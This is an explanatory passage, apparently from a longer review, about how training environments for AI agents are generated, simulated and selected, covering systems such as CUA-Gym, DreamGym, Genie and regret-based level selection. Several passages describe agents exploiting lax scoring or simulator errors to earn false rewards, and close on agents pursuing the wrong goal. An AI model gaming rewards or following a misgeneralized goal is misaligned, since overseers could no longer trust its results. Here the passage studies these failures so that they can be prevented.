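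Environments are harder to write for agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each task needs an application in the right starting state, such as a half-finished spreadsheet, and a program that checks whether the agent has changed that state correctly. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert needs hours to prepare one such task by hand.

The pipeline splits the work between two coding agents. The Generator prepares two virtual computers, one in the starting state and one with the task completed. The Discriminator writes the scoring program. It can see the request and the two computers, but not the code the Generator used to prepare them. If one agent did both jobs, it would tend to write a program that checks for its own procedure, and that program might fail an agent that completed the task in another way.

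The two agents keep revising their work until, among other conditions, the scoring program distinguishes the starting state from the completed one. This would catch a scoring program that gives full marks to an agent that does nothing. But the Discriminator still sees one particular completed state, so it could mistake an incidental detail, such as which copy of *Dracula* Ana received, for a requirement.

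Several language models then vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. A capable agent then attempts the task to confirm that it is solvable and that the score reflects success. The finished collection contains 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications.

A similar group of agents wrote the web applications. One studied the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the code, and a third clicked on every interactive element and reported any differences from the specification. The developers chose which products to imitate partly from data on US occupations and on how people use AI. A program can load any starting data into each application, so the same imitation mail service can have an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next. Each application also keeps sessions separate, so many agents can train at once without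 seeing one another's changes.

### What a generated environment costs

The table compares the systems. The costs are what the developers paid for language models to generate the environments and do not include staff or training.

| System | Size | What varies | What decides success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World | 1,978 environments | Theme, data, tools | Model judging criteria, or a script | – |
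| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | Theme, data, tools | Model informed by changes in the database | About $0.57 per environment |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | Theme, tools, rules | Share of checks passed | $1.02 per environment, $0.06 per task |
| AutoForge | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks | Tools, length and difficulty of tasks | Exact match with saved data | – |
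| AutoEnv | 65 environments | Dynamics, observations, rewards | The environment's own score | $4.12 per environment |
| RandomWorld | 12,000 environments | Tools and how they combine | Exact match with the answer | About $0.01 per environment |
| AutoWebWorld | 29 websites, 11,663 solutions | Pages, actions and their effects | Reaching a goal state | About $3.77 per website, $0.04 per solution |
| CUA-Gym | 110 applications, 32,112 tasks | Applications, starting data | Separately written scoring program | – |

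These prices are far below the roughly $20,000 that SemiAnalysis reports for a cloned website, but the environments are different. In RandomWorld, an environment is a single task with a handful of tools, which helps explain why it costs a cent. An environment in Agent World Model has ten tasks and a full database. The clones that AI companies buy are supposed to look and behave like a specific product, and none of the tests in AutoEnv or EnvScaler measures that. Li and colleagues likewise find that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world.

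Judging the agent's attempts also adds to the cost of generating environments. Agent World Model's judge costs about $1.80 per training step, which covers up to 1,024 attempts. At that rate, judging the 96 steps of its longest training runs would cost about $170, compared with about $570 to generate all 1,000 environments. In AutoForge, the language models took about six times as long to run as the environment's own code.

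### What AI companies disclose

ByteDance researchers helped write Agent-World, and Alibaba researchers helped write AutoForge and CUA-Gym. Outsiders can't fully repeat the training in these papers, even though the descriptions are fairly detailed. For example, Agent-World used GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, to generate its environments, but the agents it trained first learned to imitate 40,000 attempts by an internal ByteDance model.

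Companies have said less about the environments behind their main products. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab have described ways of generating environments with code, but released neither the pipelines nor the environments. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes a process much like Agent-World's, in which an agent gathers data from the internet, writes tools, and creates a task together with a solution and a verifier. The solution may use only the tools and its own calculations, so no task depends on direct access to the database. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

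Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a larger set of tools, with more than 3,000 real ones from GitHub and over 20,000 synthetic ones. Many had no working program behind them, so a language model simulated their replies. Moonshot used real software mainly for coding tasks.

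## Can a learned simulator replace a coded environment?

A learned simulator, or world model, extends the idea of Moonshot's simulated tool replies to the whole environment. It predicts the next observation, and often the reward, from the history and the agent's latest action.

### One turn in text

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present DreamGym, whose simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on recorded attempts. It computes

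(next state, reward) = M(history and action, similar past steps, task)

Suppose an agent doing the mug task types "open drawer 1". A turn might go like this:

1. The system searches a store of past steps for similar ones, such as other drawers opening, and gives them to the simulator with the task and the history.
2. The simulator reasons in writing that the drawer was closed, so the command works and reveals the contents.
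3. It writes the observation: "You open drawer 1. In it, you see a mug 1 and a pencil 2."
4. It gives a reward of 0, because the mug isn't on the desk yet. Only the last step of a successful attempt earns 1.

In the coded version of this household, the mug's location is set before the agent looks for it. In the simulated version, the location is undetermined until the simulator writes a sentence about it, and that sentence is then the only record. When Chen and colleagues hid the history from the simulator, another language model rated its observations as much less consistent.

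For websites, the simulator writes a short list of the page's elements instead of the HTML. Chen and colleagues argue that training needs only varied and informative experience in which actions have the right consequences, not perfect realism.

### How the agents did outside the simulator

The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them in the original benchmarks. The table gives success rates for GRPO, averaged over the three models, with imitation of recorded attempts for comparison.

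| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| Original environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Simulator, then original | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

In WebShop, agents trained only in the simulator nearly matched those trained in the original environment, but in ALFWorld they fell short. With a second algorithm, PPO, there are 12 comparisons across the two environments. The simulator-trained agents scored lower in ten, and their average across all 12 was 3.7 points lower. With 5,000 steps of practice in the original environment added, they beat the baseline in nine and were never more than 1.2 points behind.

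The zero in the table doesn't count the simulator's own training data, which came from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts per environment, or 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at roughly ten steps per attempt. Developers can reuse recordings, and agents trained in a simulator built from only 10,000 steps still solved more than half of the WebShop tasks. But in ALFWorld, plain imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning in the simulator.

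The apparently clearest win, on WebArena, is a difference of about 19 of 165 tasks against 11. (The paper's text puts success above 30%, but its table has no score above 14.5%.) The baseline was also weak, because the researchers could run only four servers, had to reset them by hand, and kept attempts that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The result shows that a simulator is easier to train in than a set of real websites that is awkward to run. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how accurately the simulator predicts those websites.

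Most of these tests take place in the environment that the simulator imitates. In a cross-domain test, agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better in WebArena than models trained in WebArena by imitation. Transfer from websites to ALFWorld was much worse.

### Simulators that follow instructions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a much larger simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. It covers seven domains, including command lines, search engines and phones, and developers can instruct it in ordinary language. In one example, it is told to simulate a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking.

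The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to collect information from the web, once with a live search engine and once with simulated searches about invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones. Before training, the agent scored 34.0 on WideSearch, a benchmark that uses the real web. After 60 training steps, it scored 45.6 when trained with the live engine and 50.3 when trained with the simulated one.

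This is some of the best evidence for learned simulators, but the two conditions differed in more than the source of the search results. The team told the simulator to keep full answers out of the search snippets. Agents trained on it learned to open more pages (4.0 per attempt, up from 2.5), while those trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5. Shortening the live engine's snippets might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

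Giving the simulator instructions also mattered for tool use. Without them, simulated training changed the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5 on one benchmark and from 21.5 to 24.6 on another. With them, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The instructions described hidden facts, such as database contents and permissions, taken from successful attempts with real tools, so the simulator had much less to invent. On a benchmark of assistant work, training with the specialized simulator raised the agent's score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary Qwen model.

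Even the specialized simulator's predictions averaged only 58.7 out of 100 when a judge compared them with real responses, though this was the highest average of the models tested. Its score for search was only 37.8, yet search training produced the largest gain. An agent can learn how to search from an invented world that doesn't match today's web, so fidelity scores are a poor guide to training value.

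### How errors build up

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that a 50-step episode contains no error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a simulator predicts 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, about 64% of 50-step episodes contain at least one error, compared with about 18% of ten-step episodes. To keep 90% of 50-step episodes free of errors, the simulator would need to predict about 99.8% of steps correctly.

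Assuming that the simulator's errors are independent is optimistic, because its earlier output becomes part of its input. If it wrongly shows the mug in place after the agent took it, later observations will probably be wrong too. The share of episodes without errors is still 36% if the simulator is 98% accurate at each step until its first mistake, but the other episodes contain more errors than they would if errors were independent.

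The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned text simulators reach about 99% accuracy per step in ALFWorld and SciWorld, but do much worse in WebShop, where the range of possible pages is much wider. Even at 99% accuracy per step, only 61% of 50-step episodes are free of errors. A more direct measure is the share of attempts that succeed in the simulator and also succeed when replayed in the real environment. This share stays high in the structured environments and drops in the open-ended ones.

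Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the real environment. It subtracts a penalty for the simulator's errors from the improvement measured in simulation:

2 · [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ · R_max · ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state. R_max is the highest reward for one step, and γ discounts later rewards, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps count. With a horizon of 50 steps (γ = 0.98), perfect rewards, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.02, the penalty is 196. The highest possible return is only 50, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The theorem assumes the worst case for every error, and DreamGym's results show that actual performance can be much better.

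### Harmless errors and harmful ones

How much a simulator's error harms training depends on whether it changes the best action. If the simulator puts a pencil in the drawer where the coded household has a pen, the agent can still learn to find mugs. Such mistakes may even help, like the unrealistic colours that Tobin and colleagues gave their simulated objects. But if dirty mugs come out clean without washing, the agent learns to skip the sink and then fails in the coded household.

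Text-similarity measures can miss this difference. Li, Wang and colleagues describe predicted shop pages that match the real page almost word for word but omit the product the agent must buy. A page with different wording may still lead to the right click. One method they cover, BehR, therefore trains the simulator so that a fixed reference agent would act the same way on the predicted page as on the real one.

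Reinforcement learning can also make a rare error common. If an odd command leads the simulator to wrongly report success, attempts that use it get a positive advantage, and the agent uses it more often. A 98% accuracy measured on recorded attempts then no longer applies to the agent's new attempts. Exploration has a similar effect because it leads the agent into situations absent from the simulator's training data, where the simulator's replies become less like those of any real system.

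Developers can limit the damage by grounding the simulator in information it didn't generate. One way is to retrieve past steps. Without this retrieval, success in DreamGym's WebShop experiment fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. Some systems keep updating the simulator while the agent trains. One of them, DynaWeb, mixes a small share of real expert attempts into the simulated ones. Code provides the firmest grounding. If a database records where the mug is, the language model can describe the drawer but can't accidentally change the mug's location.

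### One turn in a generated visual world

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 simulates images instead of text. With SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini model and trained largely on people playing video games, a turn would go like this:

1. A text prompt produces an opening view, for example a street.
2. SIMA 2 reads the image and an instruction such as "go to the red house", and chooses a keyboard or mouse action.
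3. Genie 3 generates the next frames from the action and what came before, so the street appears from slightly further along. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Google explains that Genie 3 doesn't know the agent's goal.
4. The agent acts on the new image, and the cycle repeats.

Scoring an agent is harder in a learned simulator than in a coded game. The SIMA team can check the exact positions of objects in its research environments, but in commercial games it often has to read text on the screen. A Genie world has no coded game state to check, so a person or another model has to judge success from the images.

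The risk of a false reward can also grow with the number of frames a visual judge checks. *PrimeSim* (2026), a visual simulator for robots, gives an attempt full reward if a classifier detects success in any generated frame. If such a classifier falsely detected success in one frame in 1,000, independently, a failed attempt lasting 200 frames would have an 18% chance of earning the reward.

### Demonstrations and measured transfer

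TechRepublic reports that Google tested Genie 3 by giving SIMA goals to reach in a generated world. Such a test shows that an agent can act in that world, but not that practising there improves its performance in a coded game or on a real street. The technical report *SIMA 2* (2025) measures success in commercial games and coded research environments. In the environments used for its training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as human players. Because those environments were coded, the result isn't evidence for learned simulators.

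*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound and more realistic motion. Google DeepMind says on its product page that continuous interaction lasts around a minute and warns that details and objects can shift as a simulation runs. It lists training agents like SIMA among future applications. In a robotics example, a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 generates a video of the plan being carried out. The example shows what Genie can depict, but no robot was trained or tested in it.

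Smaller robotics projects provide controlled results. *WorldSample* (2026) adds experience generated by a simulator to a robot's real practice. Across five tasks on physical robots, average success was 82%, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method for training on real robots. Success on the hardest task rose from 10% to 42%. The simulator supplements real data but doesn't replace it, and the tests used the same tasks as training.

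### Coverage or checkability

A learned simulator can cover software that developers can't copy, irreversible actions, and situations too varied to program. Zhang and colleagues consider this breadth its main advantage over code, which is easier to control and verify. A coded environment gives the same result each time, and a developer can inspect it to see why an attempt succeeded.

A less realistic environment can sometimes be better for training. Li, Wang and colleagues report that agents trained in simulation outperformed agents trained in the real environment on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks. They suggest that the simulator gave more consistent feedback than the real environment, which was noisy.

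Coded simulators have also produced strong results, including on physical robots. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only in coded simulators controlled a two-armed robot it had never used. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the untrained model succeeded in none. Both tasks in those trials had been part of its training, but a version that had practised neither task succeeded seven times. The Genie demonstrations include no comparable test outside the generated world.

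Li, Wang and colleagues recommend code for tasks with fixed rules that a developer can write down, and reserve language models for worlds that depend on broad knowledge. Many tasks involve both fixed rules and broad knowledge. In the library example, a database could track which books are on loan while a language model plays a borrower who can't remember the title. Li, Wang and colleagues consider such combinations underexplored.

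## How does a training system choose the environments an agent can learn most from?

Coded generators and learned simulators can both produce more instances than an agent has time to practise on. Many instances teach it nothing because it always succeeds or always fails on them. Dennis and colleagues called the problem of automatically choosing good ones *unsupervised environment design*. The developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as wall positions in a maze. A program called the teacher fills in the settings to make a level, and the agent, called the student, trains on it. The student's results guide the teacher's next choice, so nobody has to rank the levels by difficulty.

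### Random choice, lowest return or highest regret

Suppose the teacher can choose among three versions of the mug task, with the mug in plain view, in a drawer, or in a locked cupboard with no key. The agent earns a higher return (total reward) when it succeeds faster.

| Where the mug is | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| In a drawer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
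| In a locked cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that chooses levels at random, as in domain randomization, spends two-thirds of the training on levels where the agent has little or nothing to gain. A teacher that chooses the level with the lowest return does worse. It always picks the locked cupboard, where the agent scores 0 and learns nothing because the task is impossible.

A teacher that maximizes regret picks the drawer, where the agent's return is 0.6 below the best possible. Regret is zero for the locked cupboard, because even a perfect agent would score 0.

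Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated level, so any practical method has to estimate regret. Much of the research on environment design is about how to do this.

### PAIRED: a second student as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues estimate the best possible return by training a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, has a protagonist (the agent the developer wants), an antagonist (the second agent) and a teacher, which also learns by reinforcement learning. In a maze, each round works like this:

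1. The teacher places the agent and the goal, then adds blocks one at a time.
2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training rewards the teacher and the antagonist for high regret, and the protagonist for low regret.

If a maze is impossible, the protagonist and the antagonist both score zero, and the teacher gets no reward. The teacher gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. If faster solutions also score higher, the antagonist scores higher on easier mazes, so the teacher does best by proposing the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to propose harder mazes.

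Dennis and colleagues prove a guarantee about where this process ends. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy, and the teacher and antagonist also couldn't do better by changing theirs together. The protagonist then follows a *minimax regret* policy:

π = argmin_π max_θ [U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)]

Here θ is a level, U_θ(π) is the return of policy π on that level, and π*_θ is the best policy for it. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret than a minimax regret policy. If some policy can succeed on every solvable level, and any success is worth clearly more than any failure, then a minimax regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. However, nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only levels that the teacher can build.

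In the first experiments, PAIRED agents solved two hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and agents whose teacher minimized their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts.

PAIRED's early advantage over random levels is weak evidence for choosing levels by regret, because the comparison was uneven. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the random mazes had at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED's teacher could place 50. When both had 50, random training beat PAIRED, because random mazes with that many blocks are already complex enough to teach an agent to navigate well.

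### Level replay: keeping the useful random levels

Training a teacher is difficult because it gets little feedback for a long series of decisions. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, leave level design to chance and instead choose which levels to repeat. Their method needs only a way to return to a particular level, such as its random seed:

1. Before each episode, the system decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
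2. The agent plays the level and learns from it.
3. The system scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its own future reward.
4. When it next replays a level, it favours those with high scores and those it has not played for a long time.

The score relies on the agent's value function V, which predicts the reward still to come from each state s. After each step, the prediction error is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. The level's score is the average size of these errors, with errors further ahead counting less:

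score = (1/T) Σₜ |Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ|

T is the length of the episode, and λ controls how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. An agent that always solves a level, or always fails it, predicts the result correctly, so the errors should be largest on levels that it solves only some of the time.

The chance of replaying a level is

P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score depends on the level's rank by score, and P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played it. P_stale matters because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes during training. On Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, the best settings gave P_stale a weight of ρ = 0.1, and within P_score the top-ranked level had 1,024 times the weight of the next. About nine in ten replays therefore went to whichever level currently ranked first. Each replay also updates that level's score, so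 another level can take first place, but without the staleness term the method did no better than uniform sampling.

Agents trained with level replay on 200 levels of each game scored 28% higher on unseen levels than agents that sampled the same levels uniformly. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of the 16 games. Adding a method that alters the images raised the improvement to 76%. In one difficult maze environment, level replay with about 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from all of the roughly four billion levels. These tests all use held-out instances, but they show that choosing levels well can matter more than having more of them.

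### Learning more from less data

The original version of level replay also trains the agent on every new random level it tries. Jiang and colleagues argue that this pulls the agent away from a minimax regret policy. If a share p of training uses levels that maximize regret and the rest uses random ones, they prove that at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

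where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, this limit is 1, which rules out nothing. If the agent trains only on the chosen levels, the limit falls to zero.

Their robust version of level replay therefore uses new levels only for scoring. The agent plays each one but is not trained on the attempt. They also replaced the score with two closer estimates of regret. *Positive value loss* counts only the errors where the agent did better than it predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current prediction.

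The table shows the average return on eight unfamiliar mazes after 250 million training steps, with at most 25 blocks in each training maze. REPAIRED is a hybrid that replays levels from PAIRED's teacher.

| Method | Source of levels | How the system chooses | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | No selection | 0.4 |
| Minimax | Trained teacher | Lowest return | 0.0 |
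| PAIRED | Trained teacher | Regret against a second student | 0.2 |
| REPAIRED | Trained teacher | Regret, with replay | 0.4 |
| Level replay | Random | Prediction error | 0.5 |
| Robust level replay | Random | Estimated regret | 0.6 |

The robust version learns from only half of its attempts. When Jiang and colleagues trained it for twice as long, so that it learned from as many attempts as ordinary level replay, its average rose to 0.7.

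A similar pattern appeared in a racing game, where agents trained on generated tracks and then drove on 20 copies of Formula One circuits, which were too intricate for the generator to produce. Robust level replay did best and PAIRED did poorly. PAIRED chooses tracks by comparing two students, which works poorly if they are merely good at different things. Its teacher had found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and these became simpler over time, so the protagonist ended up struggling even on easy tracks.

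### ACCEL: editing what already works

Random search becomes less effective as the number of settings grows, because few random levels are of the right difficulty. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, make new levels by editing useful old ones. Their algorithm, ACCEL, starts with simple levels such as empty rooms and repeats these steps:

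1. It picks a stored level with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on it.
2. It makes a few random edits, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it.
4. ACCEL stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough.

The method assumes that small edits to a level usually cause small changes in regret, so levels made by slightly editing a useful one are likely to be useful too. Edits can also produce levels that look alike at first but require different behaviour. In one family of mazes, the opening view stayed nearly the same while the route to the goal changed, so the agent had to explore.

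The researchers tested the agents in generated mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt could last more than 5,000 steps, about ten times as long as in training. ACCEL agents solved 53% of the mazes, agents trained with robust level replay solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents did generalize to larger mazes, but much of their success came from roughly following the left-hand wall, a simple rule that works in any maze without loops.

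ACCEL also did well in a very different task, in which a two-legged robot walks over generated terrain. The table gives the percentage of unseen terrains that agents crossed. ALP-GMM, an older method, favours terrain on which the agent's returns are changing fastest.

| Test terrain | Level replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Gaps | 20 | 58 | 61 |
| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
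| Stairs (never in training) | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Mixed obstacles | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Extreme versions of the training obstacles | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The stairs are the only new kind of obstacle, and ACCEL's agent succeeded on them much less often than on most of the obstacles it had practised. Choosing levels well made the agent far better at the kinds of terrain its generator could produce, but prepared it only slightly for other kinds.

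Researchers still build on level replay and ACCEL. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses level replay and varies episode length at random. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents ACCEL's edits as an explicit graph of which levels lead to which.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the estimates that these methods depend on. It used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates around obstacles with a laser rangefinder. The test covered 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those that an agent trained with level replay never solved to those it always solved. A good estimate would be highest for levels the agent solved only some of the time.

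Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with this kind of usefulness, and correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Both estimates probably perform poorly because the agent sees little of its surroundings and so predicts its own returns badly. The paper's abstract states more broadly that the estimates track success rate and not regret, but the analysis covers only one agent in one environment.

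The theory itself held up in this test. When the researchers gave the system the exact regret and only solvable levels to choose from, the agent did about as well as with their own method. When the system could also choose unsolvable levels, their version of exact regret failed because they had calculated it as the agent's failure rate, which is highest on those levels.

Their method scores levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. One justification is that p is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. If every success in the mug example earned the best possible return, the returns would correspond to success rates of 90%, 25% and 0%. Learnability would then be 0.09, 0.19 and 0, so the teacher would again pick the drawer.

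When a level is solvable but the agent never solves it, regret is at its highest, but learnability is zero. Learnability is the better measure of the available signal in GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, learnability, p(1 − p), equals the variance of a group's rewards, and the agent learns nothing when that variance is zero.

The algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, estimates p directly. With its default settings, it works as follows:

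1. It runs the agent for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 random levels.
2. It calculates p(1 − p) for each level and keeps the 1,000 highest.
3. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are random.
4. It discards the set and starts again.

Rutherford and colleagues argue that average scores on a few hand-designed levels are a poor measure of robustness. They tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the small percentage where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not affect the result. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly better on each agent's worst levels. With four robots, it was better on average too. In a standard maze benchmark, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability again did better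 on the worst levels.

The worst levels still come from the training generator, so this strictly tests performance on held-out instances but doesn't test more distant transfer. The method also requires a lot of extra practice, with ten million steps for each refresh. That takes little compute in a simulator running on a graphics chip but would take a great deal for a language model using a website. The formula suits only tasks that end in either success or failure, although the researchers suggest that the variance of the returns could replace it for other tasks.

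### Regret that no training can remove

A teacher that chooses environments by regret can pick ones the agent can't learn any more from, even if it measures regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either the left or the right arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and gets 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so at best it averages 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret is still 1 however long the agent trains.

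Suppose the teacher can also build ordinary mazes, where the highest return is 0.9. Regret in these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximizes regret keeps choosing T-mazes. The agent already has the smallest possible worst-case regret, as guaranteed, but it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

The researchers confirmed this in experiments that used exact regret. In one, an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels included a clue showing which lever was correct. The others had no clue, and their rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Guessing without a clue gives a regret of about 19.7, while even the worst choice with a clue gives a regret of only 2. The agent therefore trained almost entirely on levels without a clue, and did badly even when a clue showed it the correct lever.

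ReMiDi trains the agent in stages. It first trains on the levels with the highest regret for a fixed time. It then sets aside every level that looks the same to the agent as those, and trains on the highest-regret levels among the rest. Later stages change the agent's behaviour only in situations that did not occur in earlier ones, so the original worst-case guarantee remains. The agent trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it was given a clue.

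Beukman and colleagues built these environments to expose the problem, and they say it has not been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates are inaccurate enough to break the loop, so more accurate estimates could make the problem worse. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which levels the agent can tell apart, which is rarely possible in complex software.

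Learnability does not solve the problem either, because it depends on the success rate, which can't show whether an agent is still acquiring a skill or only guessing. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25, although it has nothing left to learn.

### Prediction error, shared progress and novelty

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the estimate instead of replacing regret. They break the regret of a single action into an error in the agent's value estimate, a difference in immediate reward and a difference in future value. Positive value loss covers only the error in the value estimate. Future value also depends on whether the agent can anticipate what its actions will do, so they train a model to predict the next observation and add its average error:

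difficulty = positive value loss + α · prediction error

Another measure, *co-learnability*, is the average drop in the difficulty of the levels that the agent replays just after training on a given level. A level ranks higher if it is difficult and practice on it seems to help with other levels. The algorithm is otherwise the same as ACCEL.

After 10,000 updates, TRACED agents solved 22% more of the test mazes than ACCEL agents, in relative terms, with 6% more computing time. Across 12 kinds of maze, the average success rate was 70% with both of TRACED's additions, 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. In the walking task, the prediction error contributed more than co-learnability.

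The evidence is weaker for very large mazes. TRACED agents solved 27% of the mazes with 51 by 51 squares, compared with 20% for ACCEL agents trained for twice as many updates, but the margins of error were 23 and 25 points. ACCEL's original result at that size was 53%. Cho and colleagues ran half as many parallel copies of the environment and argue that the comparison was still fair, but ACCEL's two results differ by 33 points, much more than TRACED's 7-point lead.

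TRACED's extra term also doesn't solve the coin-toss problem. The model keeps mispredicting random outcomes however long it trains, so a level can look difficult just because it is unpredictable.

Another approach, CENIE, by Teoh, Li and Varakantham, estimates which situations the agent has already covered and prioritises levels that lead to unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't rely entirely on an estimate of regret. In the walking task, TRACED matched or beat a combination of ACCEL and CENIE with half as many updates. A new level isn't always useful, because it can be impossible.

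### Very large sets of worlds

POET (2019), an earlier system for the walking task, evolves terrains and agents together. It mutates terrains, keeps those on which an agent's return is neither too low nor too high, and favors new ones. This produces specialist agents, each suited to its own terrain. Dennis and colleagues note that this work did not examine whether the agents transfer to new environments.

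Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with POET. ACCEL produced terrain of similar difficulty and trained a single agent to cross it, with less than 0.5% of the practice according to their main results (the figure in their introduction is 0.05%). But when they recreated the settings of six terrains that POET's specialists had solved, the ACCEL agents rarely succeeded. Nine of the ten agents, each from a separate training run, solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 tries. The comparison was slightly unfair to ACCEL, because its agents faced a new version of the terrain on each try, while each specialist had to solve only one fixed version.

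DeepMind's XLand (2021) extended the idea to three-dimensional worlds that vary in their layout, objects, goals and other players. A filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. The final agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and could then take part in hand-designed games they had not trained on, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

The Adaptive Agent (2023), also from DeepMind, trained in a larger version of XLand and had a long memory. It could improve over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task about as quickly as people did. Choosing training tasks near the limit of its ability, including by level replay, worked better than choosing them uniformly at random.

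Kinetix (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks and trained an agent on tasks selected for learnability. The agent solved some hand-designed tasks it had never seen. After further training on a particular task, it did better than an agent trained from scratch, and it learned some tasks that an agent trained from scratch never learned.

These are broader kinds of generalization than solving a larger maze. However, all three projects built their test tasks from the same physics, objects and controls as the training tasks. The projects show that an agent can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but they don't test transfer to other domains.

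### When the agent has the wrong goal

Choosing levels by regret can also affect what an agent learns to pursue. In CoinRun, agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin because the two goals never conflicted in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines the case where two such goals occasionally conflict, using the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner.

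Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may well produce this mouse. If the cheese is then outside the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those mazes, it loses more than 0.45 on average. The paper's first theorem generalizes the training result. If the intended and wrong goals conflict in a share of training levels no larger than the training error ε, a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal.

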